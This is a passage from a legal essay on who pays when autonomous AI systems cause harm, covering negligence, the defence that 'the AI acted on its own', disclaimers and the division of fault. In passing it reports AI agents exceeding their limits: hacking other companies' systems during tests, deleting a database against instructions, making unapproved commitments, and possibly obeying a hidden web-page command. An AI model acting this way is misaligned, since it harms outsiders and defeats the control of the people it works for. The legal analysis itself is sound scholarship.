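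- In New York, they look closely at the facts of each case, so a developer may persuade a judge to dismiss the claim before a jury hears it.

Abungu proposes that courts of the last kind, when deciding duty, treat any personal injury from an autonomous agent's misuse, misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what people intended) or malfunction as foreseeable. Developers could still argue to the jury that a particular injury was unforeseeable. Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating object to removing foreseeability from duty, partly because nobody takes precautions against harm they cannot foresee. Abungu replies that the question would only move to a later stage, and that easier access to a jury is valuable in itself. The proposal seems a sensible compromise for bodily injury, though it would make more weak claims expensive to defend.

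Abungu also argues that developers should not benefit from unpredictability they chose. Developers could use simpler, more transparent models, but they prefer complex ones that perform better, and they deliberately let these models work out their own methods. Abungu answers that even if some unpredictability is intrinsic to the technology, building it is still a choice. How persuasive that is depends on the product. An ordinary thermostat with fixed rules can run a boiler safely using a little more energy, so the boiler firm had a real choice. No simple, transparent model can do what a large language model does, so the alternative to a general-purpose agent may be to sell nothing. Abungu's case is stronger against the defence that everyone in the industry builds systems this way, because courts have long held that a whole industry can be careless.

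Herbosch concedes that the argument from categories could fail for "strong" AI, systems with general, human-like intelligence, because their behaviour might be unforeseeable even in kind. He wrote in 2025 that existing systems were limited to specific tasks. That is still true of heating controllers, but much less so of agents that write software, browse the web and spend money. Even with these agents, a developer can often foresee the category of harm from the job it gave them. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when they broke into Hugging Face, so it would be difficult to argue that hacking was an unforeseeable kind of harm.

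Donald Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), raises the different problem that negligence may be an inadequate framework for harm to outsiders if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that an agent will cause it. This would be so even if Herbosch is entirely right about foreseeability, because a developer could know that its agents will sometimes injure people, take every precaution worth taking, and still owe the injured nothing under negligence.

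### What keeping control would have been worth

The usual way to decide whether a precaution was worth taking comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), which happens to be about an absent supervisor. A barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while the employee who should have been aboard was ashore. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on three quantities: the probability *P* that the barge would break away, the loss *L* if it did, and the burden *B* of taking adequate precautions. The owner is careless if it omits a precaution when

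*B* < *P* × *L*.

Few precautions work every time, so *B* should be compared with the part of the expected loss that the precaution would prevent.

The earlier design comparison included a basic monitoring service that cost 15 per controller and caught half the dangerous cases. Suppose that in February 2028 the firm could instead have kept a fuller service, with staff on call day and night and a remote stop. This would have cost 30 per controller, or 300,000 for all 10,000, and prevented 80% of serious scalds. Each scald costs 400,000, as the neighbour's did.

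| Risk of a serious scald | Expected harm from 10,000 controllers | Harm the full service would prevent | Cost of the full service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4,000 | 1,000,000 | 800,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 400,000 | 320,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 200,000 | 160,000 | 300,000 |

At a risk of 1 in 4,000, the firm was careless to drop control, because it saved 300,000 by exposing other people to 800,000 of avoidable harm. Dropping control was not careless at a risk of 1 in 20,000, since the service would have cost nearly twice as much as the harm it prevented. The cost of the service equals the avoidable harm at a risk of about 1 in 10,700.

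The middle row uses the risk that the neighbour's engineer estimated by simulation. The full service passes narrowly at that risk, but the formula needs to be applied with care. The basic service would have prevented 200,000 of harm for 150,000, while upgrading to the full service would have cost another 150,000 and prevented only 120,000 more. The firm should therefore have kept the basic service but need not have paid for the full one. At a risk of 1 in 20,000, even the basic service would cost more than the harm it prevents.

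Both sides will therefore dispute the probability. The right figure is what a reasonable firm would have estimated in February 2028, without hindsight. The firm may point to a first year with no serious scalds, but owners approved every new setting that year, so the record is weak evidence of how the controllers would behave without that approval. If a reasonable firm would have run a long test, a firm that never ran one should not be able to defend itself by saying it thought the risk was low.

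The formula applies to every precaution the firm could have taken, so the firm may be negligent even if it wins the argument about monitoring. A temperature limiter would have cost 5 per controller, or 50,000 in all. That is worth paying even if the risk is only 1 in 20,000, because the expected harm is then 200,000. The firm might also have sent one last update before closing the channel, to cap the temperature or make the owner's veto permanent. If such an update would have cost little, closing the channel without sending it was careless at almost any plausible risk. The boiler firm is therefore likely to lose in negligence whichever row of the table is right.

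### When reasonable care leaves the victim unpaid

A more careful firm might win. Suppose it tested its controllers thoroughly, fitted a good limiter, sent a final safety update and told owners what to check, leaving a 1 in 20,000 risk of a serious scald from rare faults that these precautions missed. It then closed its channel because monitoring would have cost more than it saved.

Among 10,000 such controllers there is still roughly a 39% chance that at least one person suffers a serious scald. If that person is the neighbour, a negligence claim fails, because the firm was not careless at the design stage or when it gave up control, and it had no later information that called for a warning. The neighbour bears the 400,000 loss. The woman in the shop in *Hammontree* was in much the same position. The Hand formula determines which precautions are worth their cost, and the people who suffer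 the remaining harm bear the loss. Hawthorne's question is about this gap, and closing it would require some form of liability without fault.

A jury might not apply the formula so strictly. Keating, whose work Abungu discusses, argues that people should prevent physical injury as far as they reasonably can, even where a cost-benefit comparison would let them stop sooner. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, warns companies that jurors may treat an AI system's unexpected conduct as foreseeable evidence of inadequate safeguards. So the careful firm might lose anyway, which would help this neighbour but give other firms less reason to be careful.

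Victims of careless firms can also go unpaid if they cannot afford to prove what happened inside the company. Ramakrishnan proposes that a clear malfunction in an AI model should be enough on its own to let a jury find the developer careless. Courts already allow a similar inference about some accidents that rarely happen without negligence, under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). In a stronger version of the proposal, the developer would have to prove that it took reasonable care. The boiler firm would find that hard, but the careful firm could produce its test results and cost estimates, so the neighbour would still recover nothing from it.

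## The defence that the AI acted on its own, and how the loss is shared

Whichever claim the neighbour brings, the firm can respond that nobody at the company chose to overheat the tank, because the controller arrived at that behaviour on its own. The maker of an ordinary water heater could not offer this defence.

Defendants who say that the AI acted on its own can be making any of three arguments. The first is that the AI is the responsible party, so the claimant has sued the wrong defendant. The second is that the AI's act was a *superseding cause*, a later event so independent and unforeseeable that it relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability. The third is that nobody can prove what caused the harm when a system makes its own choices. The third is the strongest, and a firm can win with it even if the other two fail.

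### Blaming the AI itself

A court can order only a legal person to pay damages. Human beings and companies are legal persons, and a claimant can collect from their assets. AI systems are not legal persons under American or EU law, so the neighbour cannot sue the controller, which also has no assets.

In 2017, as Mukherjee and Chang note, the European Parliament suggested that the European Commission consider making robots "electronic persons", but the EU has not done so. An electronic person could compensate its victims only if somebody gave it money or insurance, and its developer would have a reason to give it very little. Legal personhood might not free the developer from liability anyway, since employees are legal persons and their employers still have to pay for wrongs they commit in the course of their work.

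The best-known case in which a company tried this defence is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), which the California Senate Rules Committee describes in *AB 316* (2025), its analysis of a bill to ban the defence. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-fare ticket to travel to his grandmother's funeral and apply for a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused him the discount because its actual policy required passengers to apply before flying. When he brought a claim, Air Canada said that he should have followed the chatbot's link to the correct policy, and it denied responsibility for what the chatbot had told him.

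Christopher Rivers, a member of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including fees. He wrote that the airline was in effect arguing that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", a phrase news reports often attribute to the airline itself. He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page.

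*Moffatt* concerned a small sum and was decided by a tribunal whose rulings bind no other court. Air Canada had deployed the chatbot and could have corrected or removed it at any time. The case is good evidence that a judge would find it absurd to blame the software, but it did not involve a developer that had given up control.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, takes much the same view of AI agents as Rivers took of the chatbot. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, he was asked about an OpenAI agent that had hacked an Australian government website. Townhall's *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (2026) quotes his answer. He called agents tools and said he would keep resisting the idea that they "have wills and desires of their own". He added that when companies had announced that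 their agents broke loose, the audit trails often showed that people had told the agents to do what they did.

That last claim is too sweeping. OpenAI had set its agents a hacking test before the Hugging Face intrusion, but it had tried to isolate them, and nobody told them to attack another company. The PocketOS agent's instructions prohibited what it did. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) gives a better reason for Ferguson's conclusion: the agent never exceeded the access people had given it. An agent may choose its own steps, but its power to do damage comes from whoever supplies its credentials and sets its limits.

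Ferguson also said that the man "who wielded the hammer" should suffer the consequences. This comparison is of limited help to victims, because the man with the hammer is the user, and the toolmaker usually owes nothing. Brinsa points out that Ferguson took a narrow view of toolmakers' liability in 2024, when he dissented in an FTC case against Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews. He thought a provider should be liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that the customer would use the tool to break the law.

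The FTC set aside its order against Rytr in December 2025. This followed a government plan that, according to Mondaq's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence*, required the agency to review orders that unduly burdened AI innovation. Under Ferguson's approach, the boiler firm could not blame its controller but could still try to blame the owner.

His remarks do not bind any court, and the neighbour could not sue under the FTC's consumer protection powers. But the remarks indicate how the agency may treat AI companies. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that the FTC has opened a formal investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR. An agent's autonomy may matter more under hacking law. Zweifel-Keegan also reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor, told a Senate subcommittee that the main federal hacking statute applies only if a person intentionally accessed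 a computer, which is difficult to prove against a company whose agent did the hacking unprompted. The neighbour's claims don't require proof that anyone intended the scald.

### The AI's act as a superseding cause

A superseding-cause defence accepts that the firm may have been careless but holds that something later broke the connection between its carelessness and the injury. In California the defendant has the burden of proof. The state's standard jury instruction requires it to prove four things about a third party's conduct, and the firm would have trouble with three of them:

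| What the defendant must prove | The boiler case |
|---|---|
| The conduct came after the defendant's own | True, since the overheating began 17 months after the sale |
| A reasonable person would consider it a highly unusual or extraordinary response to the situation | Doubtful, since a controller that seeks cheap hot water has an obvious reason to overheat the tank at night |
| The defendant had no reason to expect such wrongful conduct | Doubtful, since a long simulation would have revealed the strategy |
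| It caused a different kind of harm from the kind to expect from the defendant's conduct | False, since scalds are an expected danger of equipment that heats water |

The defence also requires a third party, so the firm would be asking the court to treat its own product, the controller, as one.

Even a real stranger's carelessness often doesn't break the causal connection. In *Derdiarian v. Felix Contracting* (1980), a contractor was working on a gas main in a street near New York City with only a flimsy barrier to keep traffic out. A driver who had neglected to take his epilepsy medication had a seizure and crashed into the site. His car hit a worker, and liquid enamel heated to 400 degrees Fahrenheit splashed onto the worker from a kettle. New York's highest court upheld the contractor's liability. A proper barrier was needed because a car might enter the site, and it made little difference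 that this one entered because its driver had a seizure. Similarly, the boiler firm needed a temperature limiter because something might overheat the tank, and the controller's own learning is one of the more obvious possible causes.

The firm would have a better defence if a criminal had broken into the controller over the owner's home network and turned up the heat. But a court would ask how the criminal got in. If it was through a security hole discovered in 2028, the firm could have repaired it had it not closed its update channel that February. Giving up control would therefore weaken the defence where it is otherwise most plausible.

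If the controller did something bizarre, such as sending threatening emails, the firm might well defeat a negligence claim because nobody could have foreseen that kind of harm. Calling the controller's act a "superseding cause" would add very little to that defence.

### The responsibility gap

These legal arguments draw on a philosophical one. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias started from the principle that people are responsible for a machine only if they have enough control over it, which requires being able to predict its behaviour. A machine that keeps learning in use acts on rules that its manufacturer did not write and its operator may be unable to inspect. Matthias concluded that it would be unjust to hold either of them responsible for what it learns, and that the machine can't take responsibility itself. He thought that society had to either stop using such machines,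 which he considered unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility could not close.

Deborah Johnson, in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015), replied that the technology does not create a responsibility gap by itself. People decide whether to release a machine they don't understand and who will answer for it, and they can decide differently. Her reply is particularly strong against the boiler firm, because Matthias was worried about manufacturers that lose control because of how learning works, whereas the firm also closed a channel that gave it some control.

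Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci's *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) separates blame from other kinds of responsibility, such as the duty to explain a decision or to prevent harm. Someone can have those duties even if nobody deserves blame, and the same is true of a duty to pay compensation. The law has long made people pay for harm caused by things they cannot fully predict. Mukherjee and Chang cite the old rule that owners are liable for damage done by their trespassing animals. They add that AI systems reason in a way that animals do not. That difference is real, but it hardly seems a reason to hold a developer to a lower standard than an animal's owner.

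Matthias's argument does not show that nobody can be liable. It also demands more foresight than negligence law, which requires a developer to foresee only the general kind of harm. But he was right that fault-based liability leaves some victims without compensation, such as someone scalded even though the firm took reasonable care.

### When nobody can prove the cause

Mukherjee and Chang have restated the problem for AI agents, whose autonomy they called "stochastic, dynamic, and fluid" in 2025 and renamed *fluid agency* in 2026. Such an agent's behaviour varies by chance, develops along with its user's, and adapts to the setting. For example, two researchers who ask the same agent about climate policy may receive reports based on different kinds of evidence because the agent happened to find different journals.

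Matthias feared that no human controlled the machine, while Mukherjee and Chang worry that nobody can separate the user's contribution from the agent's. They expect attribution to be easier when the AI has either no autonomy or complete autonomy. They also warn of "crumple zones", in which the blame falls on the nearest human.

A defendant who says the AI acted on its own can argue that the claimant cannot prove the defendant's carelessness caused the harm. This argument is serious, especially when the defendant has the records.

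It does not work in the boiler case, where the engineer's tests traced the overheating to the learned weights. The neighbour also doesn't need to explain why the controller learned its strategy, because a limiter would have kept the water at a safe temperature whoever had influenced the learning. A claimant who can name such a precaution can avoid most of the problem Mukherjee and Chang describe.

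American courts can also help a claimant who knows that one of several careless people caused an injury but can't tell which one. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired at a quail in the direction of a third man, and a pellet hit him in the eye. The injured man couldn't prove whose gun it came from. California's Supreme Court made each hunter liable unless he could show he had not fired it. A claimant might use the same rule against a developer and a deployer who were both careless with an agent. The rule would not help if only one of them had been careless and nobody could tell whether that carelessness caused the harm.

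Suppose an AI agent wires a small charity's money to a fraudster, and the agent's logs are gone. It may have followed a careless instruction from its user, obeyed a hidden command on a web page, or made a mistake. The charity could easily lose in an American court unless it can find a safeguard that would have stopped the payment in all three cases. A person with a physical injury would have a better chance in the EU, where courts can sometimes presume causation.

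### What California's statute bars

California has banned the simplest version of the defence through *Civil Code section 1714.46* (AB 316), which took effect on 1 January 2026. The purpose was to rule the argument out before any defendant won with it. The Senate Rules Committee conceded that it knew of no defendant who had used the defence successfully, and its only example of an attempt was *Moffatt*, a Canadian case.

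Subdivision (a) defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that varies in its level of autonomy and can infer from its input how to produce outputs that influence "physical or virtual environments". The boiler controller fits this definition because it infers from temperatures and energy prices how to run a burner. A thermostat that only follows fixed rules probably does not.

Under subdivision (b), a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI "may not assert" that it "autonomously caused the harm". The law firm Baker Botts reads this as covering the whole supply chain, including a company that could see little of how the system worked. The ban applies as soon as the claimant *alleges* that the AI caused harm, so the neighbour does not have to prove this first. A developer that gave up control still developed the system, so closing the update channel does not take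 the boiler firm outside the statute.

Under subdivision (c)(1), the defendant can still raise any other affirmative defence (one that the defendant has to prove), "including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability". Under subdivision (c)(2), it can also present other evidence about the comparative fault of "any other person or entity".

Technet and the California Chamber of Commerce had objected that the bill might prevent a defendant from presenting any evidence about an AI system, even evidence relevant to who or what caused the harm. The Senate amended the bill on 2 September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remained available.

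The amendment leaves unclear whether a defendant can argue that the AI's own independent behaviour was a superseding cause. Paragraph (1) seems to preserve the superseding-cause defence, since it is an affirmative defence and depends on foreseeability. But if the AI's behaviour is the only superseding cause, the defendant is in effect making the argument that subdivision (b) bars. A court should probably reject it, since the ban would otherwise have almost no effect. The judge could still let the jury hear how the controller learned, as evidence of what the firm could have foreseen, and instruct them that the controller's independence is not a defence.

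| What the boiler firm might argue | Probable result under section 1714.46 |
|---|---|
| The controller chose the strategy itself, so the firm is not responsible | Barred |
| The learned strategy was a superseding cause | Probably barred |
| Long testing gave no sign that controllers might overheat tanks | Allowed, as evidence about foreseeability |
| The boiler's own thermostat had failed and would have overheated the water anyway | Allowed, as evidence about causation |
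| Someone else's carelessness contributed to the scald | Allowed, as evidence of comparative fault |

The statute does not impose strict liability, as Baker Botts emphasises. The neighbour still has to prove causation and either carelessness or a defect. The statute may be less powerful than Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who introduced the bill, suggested when she called it a "simple but powerful guardrail" in her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*. It is simple, but it removes an argument that was likely to fail and leaves defendants the better ones.

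The statute may have a more practical effect when a jury divides the blame. Without it, a developer might ask jurors to assign 40% of the fault to the AI, which would harm victims because an AI system cannot pay its share. The California Civil Code allows evidence about the fault of another "person or entity", and an AI system is neither in any ordinary legal sense.

### Benavides v. Tesla

In *Benavides v. Tesla* (2025), a jury divided responsibility between a driver and the maker of a partly automated system. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, in 2019 with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked vehicle. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the parked vehicle. She died, and he was badly injured.

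Tesla blamed McGee, who had taken his eyes off the road and had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control. The claimants answered that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, did too little to keep them attentive, and encouraged them to trust it too much.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found that the car's design was defective and that Tesla had failed to give adequate warnings. It put 67% of the responsibility on McGee and 33% on Tesla. The jurors valued the claimants' losses at $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $42.6 million. They also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, bringing its total to about $243 million. McGee had already settled with the claimants, and Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million. In February 2026 the trial judge,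 Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Tesla had said it would appeal.

So the manufacturer was still liable even though a human was twice as much to blame. A manufacturer that blames its own software should find it even harder to escape liability. The case also shows the value of records. Tesla said it could not find important data from the crash, but an expert hired by the claimants recovered it from the car's computer.

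But *Benavides* offers little guidance on systems that change or developers that give up control. The complaint was about how Tesla designed and sold Autopilot, and the company could still update its cars. McGee could also have steered or braked if he had watched the road, whereas the boiler owner had no warning.

### Deciding who was at fault

Juries have wide discretion over the percentage of fault they assign to each party. Yao's method of reading an agent's log stage by stage offers a more systematic way to allocate fault. A court using it would ask whether a human had set an overall goal, whether a chain of logged steps connected that goal to the harmful step, and whether the harmful step was within the agent's permissions. It would also ask whether the agent took a high-risk step without confirmation, such as one that was irreversible or affected outsiders.

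The answers place the harmful step in one of these categories, each with its own legal model:

| What was happening | Legal model | Who is mainly responsible |
|---|---|---|
| The human directed each step | Ordinary product law | The user, unless the tool was defective or lacked warnings |
| The human set the goal and the AI chose the means | Hiring an independent contractor | The developer or deployer, if it set too few limits |
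| The AI gave advice and the human followed it | A professional relying on a consultant | The human, unless the AI concealed its uncertainty |
| The AI pursued a goal of its own | An employee who abandons the job for private business | The developer, for a defective design |

Under this scheme, the man whose agent committed him to a sponsorship in Davos would probably owe little, because he set a goal but never approved the expensive way the agent pursued it. The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), who filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, would be mainly at fault if the program had displayed a warning to check its citations.

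Yao also suggests a standard of care under which developers of agents should build in confirmation before high-risk actions, make the agent's uncertainty visible, check regularly that it is still pursuing the user's goal, and keep logs that nobody can secretly alter. If the logs are missing, a court could infer that they would have counted against whoever controlled them. A user who knowingly turns off a useful approval step may deserve a larger share of the blame, but turning it off would not authorise everything the agent does.

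The boiler owner set a goal, cheap hot water, and the controller chose the means, so Yao's contractor model applies. The approval step ended because the firm had designed it to, and the owner never chose to remove it. Most of the responsibility should therefore fall on the firm, which seems right.

The legal models fit AI less well than Yao implies. A careless independent contractor pays for the harm, as does an employee who abandons the job. An AI system can't pay, so Yao makes the developer liable in its place. That may be good policy, but it doesn't follow from the contractor and employee cases, and the claimant would still have to prove a defect or carelessness. The scheme helps a jury decide who should bear most of the loss, but not whether that share should be 60% or 80%.

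### Dividing the neighbour's 400,000

Suppose two more people contributed to the scald. A heating installer connected the controller but left out a mixing valve, which the local plumbing code required and which would have cooled the water before it reached the tap. The owner skipped the boiler's yearly service, at which a technician would have noticed the overheated tank. The jury puts 60% of the fault on the firm, 30% on the installer and 10% on the owner. It finds that the neighbour was not careless, so the award remains 400,000. By then the firm is insolvent and can pay nothing.

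In California, each defendant is liable for the whole economic loss, here 250,000, whatever its percentage of fault. Lawyers call this *joint and several liability*. For pain and suffering, here 150,000, each defendant owes only its own percentage.

The neighbour would collect the economic loss from the installer, who probably has business insurance. The installer also owes 30% of the 150,000, or 45,000, for a total of 295,000. The owner pays 10% of the 150,000, or 15,000. The firm's 60%, or 90,000, goes unpaid.

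The installer has then paid nearly three-quarters of the total loss, though it was only 30% at fault. It can ask the owner to contribute, and California courts divide an insolvent defendant's share among the solvent ones in proportion to their fault. The installer and the owner would therefore split the 250,000 three to one. In total, the installer would pay 232,500 and the owner 77,500, and the neighbour would still be 90,000 short. The installer's contract might entitle it to reimbursement from the firm, but the firm is insolvent and could pay very little.

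Different rules produce very different results from the same percentages:

| Rule | Installer pays the neighbour | Owner pays the neighbour | Unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, if the installer only fitted the controller | 295,000 | 15,000 | 90,000 |
| California, if the installer also sold it | 385,000 | 15,000 | 0 |
| Each defendant owes only its own percentage, as in Florida | 120,000 | 40,000 | 240,000 |
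| Each defendant owes the whole loss, and the neighbour collects from the installer | 400,000 | 0 | 0 |

The second row differs from the first because California courts hold businesses that sell the same defective product jointly liable for all the harm the defect causes, including pain and suffering. An installer that sold the controller would probably have to pay the firm's 60% as well as its own 30%.

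The EU directive also makes the businesses liable under it jointly responsible for the whole loss, and the carelessness of an outsider, such as the installer, does not reduce what they owe the neighbour. If a solvent importer had brought the controllers into the EU, the neighbour could collect the full amount that national law allows from the importer.

If the firm were solvent, the neighbour could collect 340,000 from it in California, which is the economic loss plus the firm's 90,000 share of the pain and suffering. If the firm persuaded the jury to move 40 of its 60 percentage points of fault to the controller itself, it would owe 60,000 less, and the neighbour could not recover that 60,000 from anyone. Section 1714.46 should prevent that shift.

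The statute cannot make an insolvent firm pay. If a developer sells its controllers, closes the update channel and then runs out of money, installers, owners and victims bear most of the loss, even if a jury finds the developer most at fault. Installers therefore have good reason to fit the mixing valve, and perhaps to refuse a controller whose maker plans to stop supporting it after a year.

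## What disclaimers, terms of use and warnings can do

In February 2028 the boiler firm told owners that it no longer controlled their controllers and accepted no responsibility for them. A court could treat this notice as a disclaimer, which would take away a right to compensation, or as a warning, which gives people information they can use to protect themselves and so may affect whether the firm did anything wrong. A disclaimer normally works only against people who agreed to it, while a warning doesn't need agreement but has to tell people something useful.

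Developers use several kinds of disclaimer:

| Kind of disclaimer | Whom it can bind | What it can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| "As is" clause | The buyer, and anyone who relies on the buyer's warranty | Removes implied promises about quality |
| Liability cap | The customer who agreed to it | Limits compensation for financial loss, but rarely for injury |
| Indemnity | The business customer that gave it | Makes the customer repay what the developer owes to outsiders |
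| Open-source licence disclaimer | People who use the software under the licence | Removes implied promises, and other claims by those users as far as the law allows |
| Public notice of lost control | Nobody, unless they agree to it | May count as a warning |

### Business customers

Disclaimers work best against businesses, because courts assume a business can read the terms, bargain over them and insure itself. The main American rules are in the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on sales that nearly every state has adopted. It lets a seller exclude the implied promise that goods are fit for their ordinary purpose. The clause must either mention "merchantability" and be conspicuous, or use a phrase buyers commonly understand, such as "as is". The seller can also exclude liability for knock-on losses such as lost profits, unless the exclusion is *unconscionable*, meaning too unfair to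 enforce. The code covers goods, so it may apply to a hosted AI service only by analogy, but ordinary contract law generally allows the same clauses.

A company in PocketOS's position could therefore easily lose a contract claim over its deleted database, whatever the AI agent did wrong.

OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024 capped its liability at the greater of $100 or the amount the customer had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. They also required any business that used the service to indemnify OpenAI against claims by outsiders arising from that use. When an AI system injures an outsider, the indemnity matters more than the cap. If a clinic uses a system under such terms and the system injures a patient, the patient can still sue the developer, which can then ask the clinic to repay the damages. But if the clinic is insolvent, the developer bears the loss. American courts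 also tend to require very clear wording before they make one company pay for another's carelessness.

In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), California's Supreme Court held that a contract cannot limit damages for wilful injury, even between businesses. Many courts apply a similar rule to gross negligence, which is an extreme lack of care. If a manager closed an update channel after learning that some units were already overheating, the company's cap on damages might be unenforceable.

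The EU directive leaves businesses fairly free to divide the cost of compensation among themselves. Article 15 bans contractual limits on liability only "in relation to the injured person", and a company that has paid the victim can seek repayment from others under national law. The directive also protects a manufacturer's advance agreement not to seek repayment from a small software company that supplies a component for its product. If the boiler firm had bought its learning software from a 12-person start-up on those terms, the firm would have to compensate the neighbour and could recover nothing from the start-up.

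### Consumers who lose money

A consumer may never have agreed to the terms. JPMorgan Chase's *Terms of use* treat anyone who visits the bank's website as having accepted them. American courts often refuse to enforce such terms if the site did not draw users' attention to them, although a bank's customers have usually signed other agreements.

The bank's terms now include a section on AI agents that makes customers responsible for an agent's errors even if it "performs unintended actions or exceeds the authority you gave it". According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan warned in October that customers who give an agent their login details will bear the resulting losses. *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (Michelle, 2026) reports similar warnings from major American banks.

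JPMorgan wrote these terms as a bank, not as the developer of the agents, so they do not decide what a developer owes. But combined with a developer's liability cap, they could leave a customer to bear most of a loss. Suppose an agent on a $20-a-month subscription sends $5,000 to the wrong account. The bank refuses to reimburse the customer, and the developer's terms cap its liability at the $240 the customer paid over the past year. If the cap is valid, the customer loses $4,760 even if the developer is at fault. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, sees the same problem in a partnership between Visa and OpenAI to build agents that make purchases. He asks why anyone would trust such a system if Visa won't take responsibility for a purchase the customer did not want.

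The federal Electronic Fund Transfer Act may override part of the bank's clause, because it limits what consumers lose through unauthorised transfers and they cannot waive that protection. But the act generally does not protect a customer who gave the login details to the person who made the transfer. Congress was thinking of relatives and acquaintances when it passed the act in 1978, so a court would have to decide whether software counts as a person here. The EU directive would not help this customer because it does not cover purely financial losses.

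### Consumers who suffer an injury

Disclaimers are much weaker against a consumer with a physical injury. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a clause that limits damages for injury from consumer goods is presumptively unconscionable. The protection has a gap, however, since the seller may still be able to sell the goods "as is", leaving no implied warranty to sue on. (A federal law, the Magnuson-Moss Warranty Act, partly closes the gap by preventing a seller that gives a consumer a written warranty from disclaiming the implied ones.)

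An injured consumer is therefore better off suing in tort. In *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors* (1960), Helen Henningsen's husband bought her a new Plymouth, and its steering failed ten days after delivery. The printed terms limited the manufacturer's obligation to replacing defective parts for 90 days or 4,000 miles. New Jersey's Supreme Court refused to enforce the limit and allowed Helen, who had signed nothing, to recover for her injuries. *Henningsen* was a warranty case, but courts soon reached the same result under strict product liability. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* now provides that disclaimers and waivers do not bar an otherwise valid claim for injury from a new product.

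Negligence waivers have a better chance. Skiers and gym members sign them all the time, and American courts often enforce them. The leading case on their limits is *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963). A university hospital in Los Angeles admitted Hugo Tunkl only after he signed a form releasing it from liability for its employees' negligence. California's Supreme Court held the release invalid as contrary to public policy. It listed the features that make a transaction unsuitable for such a waiver:

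- The business is of a type thought suitable for public regulation.
- It provides a service of great public importance, often a practical necessity.
- It offers the service to any member of the public who meets its standards.
- It has much more bargaining power than the customer.
- It uses a standard contract and does not offer protection against negligence for an extra fee.
- The customer's person or property comes under its control.

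A waiver can fail even if the transaction has only some of these features. A chatbot used for fun is probably closer to a gym, while an AI system that a patient must use to see a doctor is closer to the hospital. Home heating is a necessity and the boiler firm's terms were standard, so a waiver of the owner's injury claims would probably fail. The firm could point out that the last feature was missing by October 2028, because it no longer controlled anything in the house. This would be an odd reason to enforce the waiver, because the court included that feature to protect customers from a business's carelessness, and the firm's alleged carelessness was giving up control.

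Terms of use can also disadvantage an injured consumer without disclaiming liability. Many American contracts require customers to take disputes to a private arbitrator and prohibit them from joining a class action. Federal law generally requires courts to enforce these clauses, so a consumer with a valid injury claim may be unable to bring it before a jury.

Article 15 makes disclaimers of liability under the directive ineffective against any injured person, including a customer who clicked "I agree". The EU's 2019 Sale of Goods Directive also protects consumers who are not injured. It requires the seller of a product with digital elements to ensure that the consumer gets the updates needed to keep it in conformity with the contract, generally for as long as the consumer can reasonably expect. The seller can avoid this duty only if it specifically told the buyer before the sale that updates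 would stop, and the buyer expressly and separately accepted that. A clause in the set-up terms or a notice sent a year later does not meet this test.

### People who agreed to nothing

The neighbour accepted neither the set-up terms nor the notice, so they cannot take away the neighbour's tort claims.

Many American states, though not California, extend a seller's warranty to injured guests in the buyer's home, so the neighbour may be able to sue on the warranty made to the owner. But the neighbour would also have to accept its exclusions, and if the firm validly sold the controller "as is", there may be no warranty left to extend. The neighbour should therefore rely on negligence and product liability, to which the exclusions do not apply.

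The EU directive achieves the same result more simply, because Article 15 prevents contracts and national law from limiting liability to the injured person. A UK rule fits the boiler firm's notice even better, because it stops a business from using either a contract term or a notice to exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence.

A disclaimer in an open-source licence also binds only those who accept the licence. The widely used MIT licence provides software "as is" and disclaims all liability of the software's developers. This may prevent a claim by a company that builds the software into a delivery robot. But a pedestrian whom the robot runs over has not accepted the licence, so the pedestrian's claim depends on tort law. The EU directive exempts some non-commercial open-source software, but that exemption would apply even if the licence contained no disclaimer.

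### What a warning can change

A warning can affect the claim of someone who never saw it. A label that persuades an owner to switch off a dangerous machine also protects the owner's guests. If the owner ignores a clear label and a guest is hurt, a jury may blame the owner more and the maker less.

Warnings protect sellers less under American law than they once did. An official comment to section 402A of the older *Restatement* lets a seller assume that people will read and follow its warnings, so a product that is safe when used as directed is not defective. Under the *Restatement (Third)*, a manufacturer that could reasonably have designed out a danger generally cannot just warn about it instead, because people miss or forget warnings.

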